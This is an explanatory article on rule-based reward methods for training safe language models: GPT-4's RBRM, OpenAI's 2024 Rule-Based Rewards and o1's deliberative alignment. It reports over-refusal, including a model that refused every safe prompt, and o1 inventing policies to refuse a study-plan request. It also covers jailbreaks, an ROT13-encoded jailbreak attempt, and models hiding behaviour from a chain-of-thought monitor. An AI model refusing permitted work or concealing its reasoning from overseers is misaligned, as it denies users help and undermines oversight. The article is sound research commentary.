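| An overview of materials and steps (disallowed content) | 2.0 | −1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| A short account of the laws on explosives (safe non-refusal) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

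At a weight of 0.5, the grader has classified every answer correctly and the bomb instructions still get the highest reward. The plain refusal comes first only when the weight is above 0.75. OpenAI ran into the same problem. It computed weights for the RBRM that would "overcome undesired preferences" of the reward model, and it also rewrote some of the reward model's training data where the two conflicted. It did not publish the weights or the calculation. (Its 2024 method would fit them to data.)

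PPO can only reinforce answers that the model writes. If GPT-4 never produced a short, plain refusal, the grader would have none to reward. So OpenAI added artificial examples of the desired style to the supervised fine-tuning before PPO.

For a safe prompt, the rewards for refusing and answering are swapped, so an answer scores higher than a refusal. When asked where to find cheap cigarettes, the early GPT-4 refused, saying it could not help people obtain "illegal or harmful products". The later version suggested discount shops, duty-free and online sellers, with a reminder before and after that smoking is bad for you.

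### What the real rubrics looked like

The four-way rubric is an illustrative example. OpenAI wrote several rubrics for different kinds of content and printed three in full. These have 18, 4 and 6 options and are much more detailed than the example.

The longest rubric classifies refusals. Option A is only an apology and a statement of inability, with no reasons, no mention of safety and no use of the word "we". Option E, for users in distress, acknowledges their feelings and encourages them to seek help but does not list phone numbers. Option H, a "partial refusal", covers refusals that then make further suggestions, such as inviting more questions.

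The finished model's printed reply to a question about suicide follows option E almost line by line, but many of its other refusals end by inviting the user to ask about something else, which is option H. OpenAI did not disclose how much reward each option earned, so H may have carried only a small penalty. The grader could also be lenient, as in the printed example, where it put a message starting "My apologies" in option A even though that option calls for an apology starting with "I".

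The rubric for medical and legal advice has a more serious fault, because two of its requirements can conflict. A successful answer must encourage the user to consult a professional, and one of the sample phrases is "you should consult a qualified attorney". But the rubric also forbids definitive language, and its first example of that is "you should". An answer that used the recommended phrase could therefore fail. The rubric also rules out any specific dosage recommendation, so an answer stating the maximum daily dose of paracetamol, the most useful fact in the toothache example, would probably fail too.

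Still, anyone who reads the page can find these faults, and OpenAI could fix them by editing a sentence. If some contractors liked firm advice and others disliked it, a learned reward model might well contain the same contradiction, but nobody could locate it.

All three rubrics tell the grader to write its letter first and its reasoning afterwards. They also tell it not to begin the explanation by stating the answer, although it has already given the answer by then. A language model writes from left to right, so the explanation cannot influence the choice. It may help a person check the grader's work, but it doesn't guarantee that the grader reasoned through the question before choosing.

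### From trained labels to written instructions

During reinforcement learning for both Sparrow and GPT-4, a model checked each new answer against written rules. DeepMind trained its checking model on human judgments of whether Sparrow had broken the rules. OpenAI, which cites the Sparrow paper as related work, did not train its checking model on such judgments and relied only on a rubric and what GPT-4 had already learned about refusals, threats and medical advice.

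This made rules much easier to add and change. DeepMind's rule model could take a new rule as input, but without new attacks and labels, DeepMind would have little idea how well the model applied it. OpenAI could write a new rubric in an afternoon and use it in the next training run. That makes it practical to write the detailed, case-by-case rules that Irving had in mind, and distinguishing 18 kinds of reply to a risky request is a fair start toward them.

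Doing without human labels has drawbacks. Human labels show what people mean by a rule, including in cases that its wording doesn't settle. Developers can also set some labels aside and count how often the rule model gets them right. A prompted grader can be tested in the same way, but only if somebody collects the labels, and OpenAI reported no accuracy figures for the RBRM. Having GPT-4 grade its own output is also somewhat circular, because if the model doesn't recognise a phrase as a slur, it may write the phrase and then grade it as harmless.

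OpenAI still had human contractors rank answers for the main reward model. Some of them tried to get around GPT-4's restrictions so that their rankings would make it more robust. The RBRM only corrected the main reward model on particular kinds of prompt.

### Did the extra reward make GPT-4 safer?

OpenAI published three headline comparisons with GPT-3.5, the previous model:

- GPT-4's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content was 82 per cent lower.
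- It handled sensitive requests, such as those about medicine or self-harm, in line with OpenAI's policies 29 per cent more often.
- On RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, it produced toxic text 0.73 per cent of the time, against 6.48 per cent for GPT-3.5.

These improvements are large, but they provide very little evidence of the RBRM's effect. GPT-4 was already a more capable model. It also had additional safety prompts, new demonstrations, corrected comparisons and data from more than 50 expert red-teamers, and OpenAI attributes the improvements to the combination. The toxicity result is especially hard to attribute to the RBRM, because continuing a sentence from the web has little to do with choosing between a refusal and an answer.

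The printed examples don't settle it either. They show the early GPT-4 complying and the launch version refusing, but the launch version includes every change made in between. A few examples also show failures that remained at launch. Asked to write "I hate jews" in a form that Twitter would not remove, the launch model produced a sentence expressing "strong disagreement and dislike" towards followers of Judaism. The reply begins like a refusal but then does what the user asked. OpenAI acknowledged that such replies were not ideal, and that jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's training) still worked.

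OpenAI published no experiment isolating the effect of the RBRM on GPT-4. That would have required training the model twice from the same starting point, with and without the extra reward, and comparing both harmful answers and needless refusals. The case for the method in 2023 was therefore mostly practical, because OpenAI had used it in a flagship model and the rules were easy to write and inspect. OpenAI published controlled comparisons in 2024, when it split its rubrics into separate yes-or-no propositions.

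## OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards, 2024

In OpenAI's 2024 method, Rule-Based Rewards, a language model still checks each new answer during reinforcement learning, but it now makes a series of yes-or-no judgments, and OpenAI fits the weight of each judgment to data. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) compares models trained with and without the new reward, and a model trained on human safety labels. According to OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*, the company has used some version of the method since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini.

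OpenAI developed Rule-Based Rewards partly because mistakes in human labels are slow to fix. In one experiment, some annotators who ranked answers about self-harm preferred those that gave the number of an American suicide hotline, which is no use to someone in another country. To correct this, a developer has to rewrite the instructions and collect the labels again. Lilian Weng, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in VentureBeat's *AI models rank their own safety in OpenAI's new alignment research* that her team would discuss the nuances of a policy at length, and "by the end, the policy may have already evolved".

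### What to refuse, and how

The method starts from two documents. A *content policy* sorts requests into categories, and a *behaviour policy* sets the kind of response the model should give for each category. For the experiments, Mu and colleagues wrote a simplified content policy with four areas: erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. Every area includes some requests that the model should answer, such as classifying a hateful text or summarising a historical event. The behaviour policy has three response types.

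| Response type | What the answer should do | Example of a request |
|---|---|---|
| Hard refusal | Apologise briefly, say that it can't help, and stop | Write a malware program in C++ |
| Soft refusal | Acknowledge the user's feelings, encourage them to seek help, and decline to give any methods | "I've been so sad lately, I want to end it all" |
| Comply | Answer as helpfully as possible | Write a story in which the main character commits suicide |

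OpenAI collected about 6,700 prompts, trained on 5,871 of them and held back the rest. As with GPT-4, OpenAI sorted the prompts in advance, this time using a moderation classifier and other automatic tools to assign each prompt a response type. People agreed with 85 per cent of the automatic "comply" labels, 90 per cent of the "hard refusal" labels and 96 per cent of the "soft refusal" labels.

### Twenty-one yes-or-no questions

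A proposition is a statement about an answer that is either true or false. Mu and colleagues wrote 21 propositions, including that the answer contains a short apology, that it criticises the user's request or values, that it refers to a policy or law, and that it contains disallowed content. They had found that language models answer one narrow question more accurately than they rate an answer against a long policy. The selection of propositions depends on the response type, with 15 for hard refusals, 18 for soft refusals and 13 for compliance.

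The score for an answer takes four steps:

1. The grader receives the prompt, the answer and the instructions for one proposition, with a few worked examples. It may output only "yes" or "no".
2. The probabilities of those two tokens give the probability that the proposition is true. If "yes" has 0.72 and "no" has 0.08, one natural estimate is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9.
3. A program combines the propositions into five classes, from ideal to disallowed. It multiplies together the probabilities that belong to each class, then scales the five results to add up to 1.
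4. The program multiplies every proposition's probability and every class's probability by a weight, and adds the results to the score of an ordinary reward model.

The grader is a model that OpenAI trained only to be helpful. It labelled disallowed content more precisely than the alternatives, presumably because safety training makes a model oversensitive to such text.

The table shows how the classes apply to a prompt that calls for a hard refusal. The last column gives weights that Mu and colleagues chose by hand, as an alternative to fitting them.

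| Class | What puts an answer there | Hand-set weight |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal | A short apology and a statement of inability, with nothing added | 1 |
| Minimum acceptable style | A proper refusal with a small flaw, such as citing a policy | 1/3 |
| Unacceptable | Judging, insulting or threatening the user, for example | −1/3 |
| Illogical | A reply that doesn't follow from the conversation | −1/3 |
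| Disallowed | Any of the harmful content | −1 |

As a formula, the reward is

R_tot(p, c) = R_rm(p, c) + Σ w_i φ_i(p, c)

where p is the prompt and c the answer. R_rm is the score from the ordinary reward model. Each φ_i (phi) is a *feature*, meaning one of the probabilities from steps 2 and 3, and w_i is its weight. With the five classes included, a hard refusal has 20 features, a soft refusal 23 and compliance 18.

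The ordinary reward model was trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no requests for unsafe content, so its scores alone are a poor guide to safety. When Mu and colleagues plotted its scores on prompts that call for a hard refusal, the scores for perfect refusals, clumsy refusals and disallowed answers all overlapped. The rules therefore have to supply the whole ordering, without overriding the reward model's useful information about what makes a good answer.

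### Fitting the weights

To find weights that do this, OpenAI needed answers whose correct ranking it already knew, so it had its helpful-only model write answers with specified traits. For a prompt that calls for a hard refusal, the model wrote one perfect refusal, two refusals with randomly chosen faults, and one answer with the disallowed content. The grader, the moderation classifier and other filters checked each answer for the intended traits, and the model tried again if an answer lacked them. No one had to rank the answers by hand, because the instructions used to produce them already determined the ranking.

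The weights then minimise a *hinge loss*, averaged over pairs in which answer a should rank above answer b:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_tot(b) − R_tot(a))

The loss is zero once the better answer scores at least one point higher than the worse one. The Bradley–Terry loss from earlier sections never reaches zero and keeps falling as the gap widens.

The table below shows four possible answers to someone who asks how to build a bomb. The second column shows the score the helpful-only reward model gives each answer; these scores are invented. The last three columns show the total reward with the hand-set weights, and with those weights multiplied by 2.7 and by 10. The totals assume that the grader is certain of each answer's class and that only the classes have weights.

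| Answer | R_rm | Total, weights × 1 | Total, × 2.7 | Total, × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal refusal | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.7 | 11.0 |
| Refusal that cites a policy | 1.2 | 1.53 | 2.1 | 4.53 |
| Judgemental refusal | 1.2 | 0.87 | 0.3 | −2.13 |
| Instructions for a bomb | 2.0 | 1.0 | −0.7 | −8.0 |

With the judgemental refusal left out, the reward model alone ranks the other three answers in exactly the wrong order. The losses for the three pairs are 1.2, 2.0 and 1.8, with a mean of 1.67. Adding the class weights of 1, 1/3 and −1 brings the totals to 2.0 for the ideal refusal, 1.53 for the refusal that cites a policy and 1.0 for the bomb instructions. This corrects the order and lowers the mean loss to 0.33. The loss stays above zero because the ideal refusal scores only 0.47 more than the one that cites a policy, which scores only 0.53 more than the bomb instructions.

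The judgemental refusal is ranked wrongly. Its weight of −1/3 brings its total to 0.87, below the bomb instructions, so a model in training would learn to prefer giving the instructions to refusing judgementally. Multiplying all the weights by 2.7 puts the four answers in the right order, with at least one point between each. The loss is then zero, so larger weights can't reduce it further. At ten times the hand-set values the order is still right, but the reward model's score has little effect on the total. OpenAI describes the aim as making the rules just strong enough to enforce the safety preferences, so that the reward model can still judge qualities such as writing style.

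The real procedure adjusts each weight separately instead of scaling them all together, and it applies a mild penalty to large weights. Each response type has at most 23 weights, so fitting them takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per category were enough.

Mu and colleagues also trained models with the hand-set weights, either unchanged or multiplied by ten. Both models over-refused more than the one with fitted weights. The unchanged weights barely affected style, and only 2.9 per cent of hard refusals took the ideal form, compared with 67.5 per cent for the tenfold weights and 76.7 per cent for the fitted weights. But the model with tenfold weights was about as safe as the model trained on human safety data, and it refused far fewer harmless requests.

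The method required little direct human work. OpenAI's researchers labelled the propositions for 518 answers (268 to prompts that the model should answer, 132 for hard refusals and 118 for soft ones) and reworded the grader's instructions until its labels matched theirs. They also wrote the propositions and the two policies, which now contain most of the human judgement.

### Safer than no safety data, less safe than human data

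OpenAI compared three models about the size of GPT-4. One trained only on helpfulness data, the second added rule-based rewards, and the third added human safety data. To produce that data, annotators who had spent months labelling similar prompts rated four answers to each prompt from 1 to 7. Their guidelines followed the same two policies as the rule-based rewards: a perfect refusal of a harmful request earned a 7, a wordy one somewhat less, and disallowed content a 1. A reward model then learned from the ratings. The two safety methods therefore used much the same rules, but only the rule-based method's grader was given them during reinforcement learning.

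Researchers on the team judged answers from all three models without knowing which model wrote each one. They labeled 283 of the prompts as ones the models should answer and 70 as ones they should flatly refuse. The table gives their results, along with automatic scores on two public sets of prompts. WildChat is a collection of real chatbot conversations, from which OpenAI took 790 unsafe prompts. XSTest contains harmless questions with alarming words in them, like the one about killing a Python process.

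| Training | Safe answers, human evaluation | No over-refusal, human evaluation | Safe answers, WildChat | No over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 69.3% | 99.5% |
| With human safety data | 100% | 84.7% | 99.8% | 95.5% |
| With rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 96.0% | 99.5% |

In the human evaluation, the model trained with rule-based rewards gave less than half as many unsafe answers as the helpful-only model, and its rate of needless refusals was about one percentage point higher. The model trained on human safety data gave no unsafe answers, but its rate of needless refusals was more than 13 points higher than the helpful-only model's. In one of the paper's examples, it refused a request for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

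Mu and colleagues sum up the trade-off between safety and over-refusal in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages. Rule-based rewards score 97.1, the helpful-only model 95.8 and human safety data 91.7. This is a strange way to rank safety training, because it puts a model with no safety data ahead of the one that never gave an unsafe answer. The formula counts refusing a harmless baseball question as being as bad as giving bomb instructions, which few developers would do.

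On WildChat, the model with rule-based rewards gave unsafe answers to 4.0 per cent of the prompts and the human-data model to 0.2 per cent, roughly a twentyfold difference. The difference was nearer fourfold when measured with two other classifiers. Applying the F1 formula to WildChat and XSTest together gives 97.7 for rule-based rewards and 97.6 for human data, effectively a tie. The large advantage of rule-based rewards in the human evaluation comes mostly from WildChat prompts that the moderation classifier had flagged but the evaluators thought were fine. Most of the human-data model's needless refusals in that evaluation must have been on these prompts, because it refused only about nine of the 198 XSTest questions.

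OpenAI's summary, "comparable safety", is therefore a little generous. It is fairer to say that rule-based rewards moved the model to a different point on the trade-off. Many developers would prefer that point for a general chatbot, but some would reject it for a service used by children. The automatic prompt labels may explain some of the safety gap. The human-data model was trained with people's labels instead, and people disagreed with the automatic label on 15 per cent of the prompts that OpenAI's tools had marked as safe to answer.

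The automatic scores are also partly circular, because OpenAI's internal evaluation, on 1,338 hand-labelled prompts, uses the same propositions and the same kind of grader as the reward. If the grader consistently misses some subtle form of harm, training will reinforce it and the evaluation will not detect it. Mu and colleagues acknowledge this. As safeguards, they used new prompts, dropped the fitted weights and turned the probabilities into yes-or-no verdicts, but none of these steps would catch an error shared by the reward and the evaluation.

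Checks with other classifiers suggest that the damage was small. On WildChat, the proposition grader put the new model's safety at 96.0 per cent, OpenAI's moderation classifier at 95.9 and Meta's Llama Guard 2 at 95.2. Only Llama Guard 2 is independent, since the moderation classifier had helped to sort the training prompts and filter the synthetic answers. The grader that supplied the reward also scored the human-data model as safer than the new one, which would be surprising if it were badly biased towards the model trained on its reward.

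Neither method of safety training noticeably harmed general ability. All three models scored within about two points of each other on four standard benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

### The model that refused everything

The human-data model in those results was a second attempt. The first had refused every single prompt in the evaluation set that it should have answered. (It also had a perfect safety record.)

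The cause was that only about a third of the safe prompts came with a refusal for annotators to mark down. Annotators had instructions to collect varied answers to each prompt, but the instructions didn't specify how often a safe prompt should include a refusal. For the other two thirds of the safe prompts, they compared helpful answers with other non-refusals, which gave no evidence about whether a refusal would have been worse. The training set had 2,679 safe prompts and 2,679 that called for a hard refusal, so refusing was the right answer about three times as often as it was the wrong one.

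The reward model scored refusals of safe prompts almost as highly as helpful answers, so reinforcement learning pushed the language model toward refusing. This happened even though safety comparisons made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's data, and the rest was about helpfulness.

OpenAI repaired the data by replacing one of the weaker answers to each safe prompt with one of about 50 hand-written refusals, then retrained the reward model. The next assistant no longer refused everything, but it still refused about 15 per cent of the safe prompts in the human evaluation.

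Mu and colleagues argue that a learned reward model can miss some instructions because it learns them indirectly, from comparisons. A rule-based reward skips the comparisons, so the grader directly lowers the score whenever the model in training refuses a safe prompt.

Much of the evidence, though, suggests that a reward model's preference for refusals comes from its dataset. *RewardBench* (2024), a public test of reward models, measures how often a model gives the better of two answers the higher score. Starling-RM-34B was right on 97.4 per cent of the XSTest prompts that call for refusal and 93.6 per cent of those that call for an answer. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat scored 80.5 and 41.6 per cent, so it often preferred a refusal where an answer was better. UltraRM-13b had the opposite problem, scoring 66.2 and 94.8 per cent. Starling's results show that learning from comparisons does not always produce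 a preference for refusals. However, the test only measures whether a model can pick the better of two prepared answers, which is easier than withstanding thousands of rounds of reinforcement learning.

Over-refusal can occur without a reward model. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) tracks a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, during supervised fine-tuning on toxic prompts paired with safe refusals. For much of the training, the probability of a refusal also rose on normal prompts, to about 10 per cent.

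Written rules don't prevent it either. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) had a language model relabel Anthropic's human comparisons, using the five most relevant rules for each pair from a pool of 100. They trained reward models on the old and new labels. With 5,000 comparisons, the rule-based labels raised accuracy from 72.8 to 90.1 per cent on questions that a model should refuse, but lowered it from 94.0 to 89.6 per cent on harmless questions with alarming words. All 100 rules were about safety, so it isn't surprising that the labels undervalued good answers to harmless questions. OpenAI's method includes the proposition "fully complies" and rewards it on safe prompts, which probably matters more than the use of written rules.

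The total collapse came from a flaw in that dataset, and a better-balanced one would have avoided it. Using a learned reward model made the flaw hard to find and fix. It was invisible in the instructions, hard to spot in the data, and discovered only after a full run of reinforcement learning. Fixing it required editing thousands of comparisons and retraining two models. Lambert goes further and argues that over-optimisation of a learned reward can be managed but never eliminated, because the reward is itself an approximation.

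Training an ordinary reward model on OpenAI's roughly 27,000 synthetic answers would have helped to separate the two explanations. These answers had known rankings and included refusals of safe prompts, so the experiment would have shown whether the model still failed to learn the rules from balanced data. Mu and colleagues don't report such a run. Gaps in the data could also affect their own method, since its weights are fitted to comparisons too. If the synthetic answers to safe prompts had never included refusals, the fit would have had little basis for penalising them, though someone could have checked for this by inspecting the roughly 20 named weights.

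### Which parts did the work

OpenAI ran its ablations, experiments that remove or change one part at a time, on a smaller model trained with about 0.5 per cent of the large one's computing power. The table shows the F1 score and how often hard refusals came out in the ideal style. (In the paper's appendix, the headings for safety and over-refusal look swapped in most rows, but F1 is the same either way.)

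| Training of the smaller model | F1 | Ideal refusal style |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 89.9 | 0.0% |
| Synthetic example answers, but no rule-based reward | 92.3 | 0.0% |
| Rule-based reward, but no example answers | 92.2 | 61.7% |
| Rule-based reward and examples, but no reward model on safety prompts | 92.7 | 74.4% |
| Everything | 94.1 | 76.7% |
| Human safety data | 85.7 | 93.8% |

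The second row reflects OpenAI's use of the perfect answers from its synthetic set as examples for supervised fine-tuning as well, before any reinforcement learning. Those examples alone account for about half of the improvement in F1, though the split is rough because the standard errors are close to one point. A comparison of "rule-based rewards" with "human data" is therefore between two training methods that also differ in their fine-tuning examples.

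The rule-based reward clearly improved the style of refusals. After fine-tuning on the examples, the model wrote 56.2 per cent of its hard refusals in the ideal style. Reinforcement learning with the helpful-only reward model reduced that share to zero, but adding the rule-based reward raised it to 76.7 per cent. This kind of experiment was missing for GPT-4, and it supports the basic claim that a grader with written rules can steer a model in training. Human labels improved style even more, which counts against a method promoted for its fine control over how a model refuses.

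When OpenAI cut the human safety data to 518 answers, the number its researchers had labelled for the grader, the resulting model performed poorly, with an F1 of 81.5, and almost never refused in the ideal style. The comparison is approximate because different people labelled the two sets, but 518 labels are evidently much more useful for tuning a grader than for training a reward model.

The rule-based reward could also correct a reward model that was already too cautious. It cut over-refusals by 16 percentage points when added to the reward model trained on human safety data, and by 10 points when added to one trained on outdated safety data, where it also improved safety. That may be the most useful result in the paper for a company with years of old labels.

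#### How good the grader has to be

Mu and colleagues tried graders of four sizes. Average accuracy on the hand-labelled propositions rose from 44 per cent for the smallest to 68, 75 and then 94 per cent for the largest, which was about the size of GPT-4. The last figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers had tuned the grader's instructions on the same collection of answers.

The smallest grader answered 44 per cent of the yes-or-no questions correctly, which is worse than chance, and the breakdown by proposition suggests why. On "contains disallowed content", it was right 7.4 per cent of the time and the next larger grader 92.5 per cent. On threatening language, the figures were 2.9 and 97.6 per cent. Each pair adds up to almost exactly 100, as it would if one grader answered "yes" to nearly every question and the other answered "no". Always answering "no" would apparently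 have scored about 92.5 per cent on disallowed content, compared with the best grader's 96.9 per cent.

The size of the grader made little difference to how safe the trained model was, but larger graders clearly reduced over-refusal. The fitted weights are a likely explanation, because a negative weight reverses the verdicts of a consistently wrong grader and so makes them informative. On prompts that call for a hard refusal, the total reward built on the smallest grader ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in only 5.2 per cent of comparisons. On prompts that the model should answer, it did so in 32.7 per cent, against 1.5 per cent with the largest grader. Recognising a complete and accurate answer is much harder than recognising a refusal, and even the largest grader did worst on the proposition "fully complies", with 82.9 per cent accuracy.

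#### The mix of prompts still matters

With rule-based rewards, the balance between safety and helpfulness still depended on the share of each kind of prompt, as it had with Anthropic's 2022 assistant. When OpenAI raised the share of prompts that call for a hard refusal, safety improved but over-refusals increased, and lowering it had the reverse effect. Soft refusals had poor style at first because there were only about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as safe ones. Raising the number of soft-refusal prompts to match fixed the style without worsening the other measures.

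The choice of training prompts also matters for models that reason before they answer, even if the grader judges every answer correctly. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on harmful prompts alone soon reaches the maximum reward, while the model's answers shrink to almost nothing. Mixing in harmless prompts, with a separate reward for helpfulness, gave a better balance between safety and refusals.

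### Where yes-or-no rules run out

Mu and colleagues limit their claims to behaviour that a developer can divide into explicit propositions that are easy to judge, such as "contains an apology" but not "is a good essay". For essays, they suggest combining rules that forbid slang, for example, with human preferences that cover coherence. They already take a similar approach to safe prompts, where the rules penalise refusals and the reward model provides most of the assessment of quality.

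Rule-based rewards also require someone to come up with the rules. *AutoRule* (2025) partly automates this by having a reasoning model extract rules from preference data and using them as rewards. Models trained this way followed instructions better and over-optimised less. But the extracted rules inherit whatever the annotators preferred, including any preference for responses that list American hotlines.

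OpenAI's fix for the hotlines shows another weakness. For soft refusals, the behaviour policy counts resources or references of any kind as a flaw. This stops the model from giving an American phone number to a user in Nairobi, but also to a user in Ohio, who could use it. Judging whether a resource suits a particular user is harder than checking whether the answer contains one, and a method that relies on easy questions will tend to use the simpler check.

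Later work has loosened both constraints. The classifiers OpenAI released with *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reason over a developer's whole policy instead of one narrow question at a time. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes how OpenAI stopped training for refusals between o3 and GPT-5.

Mu and colleagues also list reduced human supervision of training as a limitation. Any bias in the grader affects every answer it scores, without thousands of human judgements to dilute it. They recommend measuring the grader's biases and continuing to use some human data. Weng was less worried when VentureBeat raised the issue with her. She said that asking people which answer is safer produces poor data, so developers keep narrowing the instructions until "you're left with the same rules we give to a model".

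Human annotators can notice when a rule makes no sense in a particular case, and complain. In weekly audits of OpenAI's human labelling, staff looked for gaps in the instructions. The grader's 518 labelled answers can reveal when it has misjudged a proposition, but not when a proposition is missing.

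## OpenAI's o1: a judge that reads the safety policy

With rule-based rewards, only the grader received OpenAI's rules, so the model in training had to learn what OpenAI wanted from its scores. OpenAI changed this in 2024 with o1, its first series of reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI trained o1 on the text of its safety specification so that the model could recall the relevant rules and apply them while it reasoned. A "judge", a grader with the specification in its prompt, then scored the answers.

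OpenAI blamed many failures of earlier safety training on two limitations. Models had to answer immediately, even when a request was borderline, and they had to infer the rules from large sets of labelled examples.

### Moving the policy from the prompt into the model

Training starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI has trained only to be helpful, and with prompts already sorted into safety categories such as self-harm.

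1. OpenAI puts the specification for the prompt's category into the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a user's message. The helpful-only model writes a chain of thought that refers to the specification, and then an answer.
2. The judge scores these samples against the same specification, and OpenAI keeps the good ones.
3. OpenAI deletes the specification from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on what is left, which is the user's prompt, the chain of thought and the answer. To predict a chain of thought that cites a rule missing from the prompt, the model has to learn the rule.
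4. In reinforcement learning, the model answers prompts without the specification. The judge, which still has it, supplies a reward.

People write the specification, but nobody writes or labels a single answer for training.

In OpenAI's example, a user wants an untraceable way to take payments for a porn site, "so the cops can't find me". The user encodes the request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places, and tells the model to respond without printing the decoded text. In its chain of thought, o1 decodes the message, goes through the policy on helping people break the law, and concludes that the encoding is a trick. It then answers only, "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that."

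OpenAI could instead have kept the specification in every prompt. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) point out that this makes prompts long and answers slow, and that the model may still overlook the relevant instruction.

A model that applies a policy from memory can remember rules that don't exist. For the *o1 System Card*, OpenAI (2024) used GPT-4o to search about 102,000 chains of thought for signs of deception. In 91 of them, the model had made up a policy and withheld information to comply with it. When one user asked for help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university, the model reasoned that this was like cheating in an assessment, called it "doping" and refused. These cases are rare (0.09 per cent), and OpenAI doesn't attribute them to deliberative alignment, but they are the kind of mistake to expect from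 a model that has learned to recall a policy it can't see.

The filter in step 2 may be less essential than it seems. williawa, a commenter on the forum GreaterWrong who has tried the method on a small scale, found that 80 to 90 per cent of unfiltered chains of thought already mentioned the relevant rules. The filter made more difference in unfamiliar settings. For example, a model trained only on single questions might cite the rules in half of the relevant longer conversations without the filter, and in 90 per cent with it.

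### One judge in place of 21 questions

Months before deliberative alignment, Mu and colleagues had split OpenAI's policies into 21 propositions because language models handled narrow questions better. Deliberative alignment returned to using the long policy. Its judge reads the specification for the prompt's category and scores the answer as a whole, so researchers don't have to write propositions or fit weights.

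According to the paper's discussion section, reprinted in *LLMs之o3*, a Chinese guide to the paper, o1's improved reasoning made such strategies more effective. The method depends on that ability both when the model writes the examples and when the judge scores them, since each task requires applying a long text sensibly.

The method's advantage is in applying rules that need judgement. A proposition can check whether an answer contains a suicide hotline, but a judge that reads the specification can also check whether the hotline suits the user's country. OpenAI says the method let it distinguish more finely than before between when to comply, refuse or give a safe partial answer.

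The judge's single score is harder to inspect than a set of named weights, though. If the model refuses too much, the cause could be a badly worded clause or how the judge interprets the policy. Changing the policy also takes more work than giving the judge a new document, because the model has learned the old text and needs new examples to replace it. As with GPT-4, the method relies on somebody sorting the prompts correctly.

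OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers, released in October 2025 with downloadable weights, also reason through a developer's whole policy before classifying a text. Here the policy stays in the prompt, so the developer can revise it and use the new version immediately. This suits services whose rules change often or that have too few examples to train their own classifier. But reasoning through a policy for every message is slow and expensive, and OpenAI acknowledged that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still be more accurate.

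### How o1 compared with GPT-4o

The table gives results from the system card as percentages. GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model without a chain of thought, and o1-preview was an earlier release in the o1 series. OpenAI wrote the "challenging" set because its models were scoring close to the maximum on the standard one.

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, standard set | 99 | 99.5 | 100 |
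| Safe answers, challenging set | 71.3 | 93.4 | 92 |
| Safe answers, WildChat | 94.5 | 97.1 | 98 |
| No over-refusal, standard set | 91 | 93 | 93 |
| No over-refusal, XSTest | 92.4 | 97.6 | 94 |

OpenAI's o1 was safer than GPT-4o and also refused fewer harmless requests, whereas earlier methods had usually improved one and worsened the other. The largest change was on harmless prompts that included images, of which GPT-4o answered 48 per cent and o1 answered 96 per cent. The share of safe answers on the matching harmful prompts fell from 99 to 96 per cent.

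OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies many known jailbreak techniques to each harmful request. Its measure, goodness@0.1, is the model's average safety against the most effective tenth of the techniques for each prompt. A model that resists 27 out of 30 techniques and gives in completely to the other three has an average safety of 90 per cent but a goodness@0.1 of zero. This scoring is sensible because an attacker needs only one technique that works. OpenAI reports a significant improvement over GPT-4o by this measure, and a better combination of StrongREJECT and XSTest scores than Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 1.5 Pro, two leading rivals at the time.

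In *On Deliberative Alignment*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz objected that people had designed these jailbreaks for models that don't reason about policies, and that attackers would soon design new ones for o1. He still thought the results were better than he would have predicted.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the judge, because GPT-4o and o1 differ in far more than their safety training. A model that can decode ROT13 and reason about the decoded text has an advantage however it learned the rules. OpenAI ran ablations that separated the two training stages. According to the paper's introduction, fine-tuning on the filtered examples gave the model a strong starting point, and reinforcement learning then refined its reasoning about safety.

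Comparing o1 with o1-preview gives a rough check on whether the judge's reward helped. In a blog post about deception in OpenAI's reasoning models, Halstead and Westover report that OpenAI trained o1-preview without the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. If so, the table shows little sign of a benefit from the reward. On the five tests, o1 did better than o1-preview on two, worse on two and the same on one. The models differed in other ways too, and the reward may have helped more against jailbreaks. But most of the gain on ordinary refusals apparently came before the judge scored answers in reinforcement learning.

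### Should the judge read the chain of thought?

The judge reads the chain of thought when it filters examples for fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning it sees only the prompt and the final answer, as BlueDot's *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from an AI safety training organisation, sets out. Halstead and Westover describe the reward stage in the same way. (The summary in *LLMs之o3* has the judge scoring both, which is almost certainly a slip.)

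The reasoning is hidden because a model penalised for describing a behaviour there may stop mentioning the behaviour but continue it. Astral Codex Ten's *Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec* compares this to a history teacher who graded pupils' written accounts of how they did their homework. The pupils wrote that they had sought out novel primary sources when they had actually used Wikipedia.

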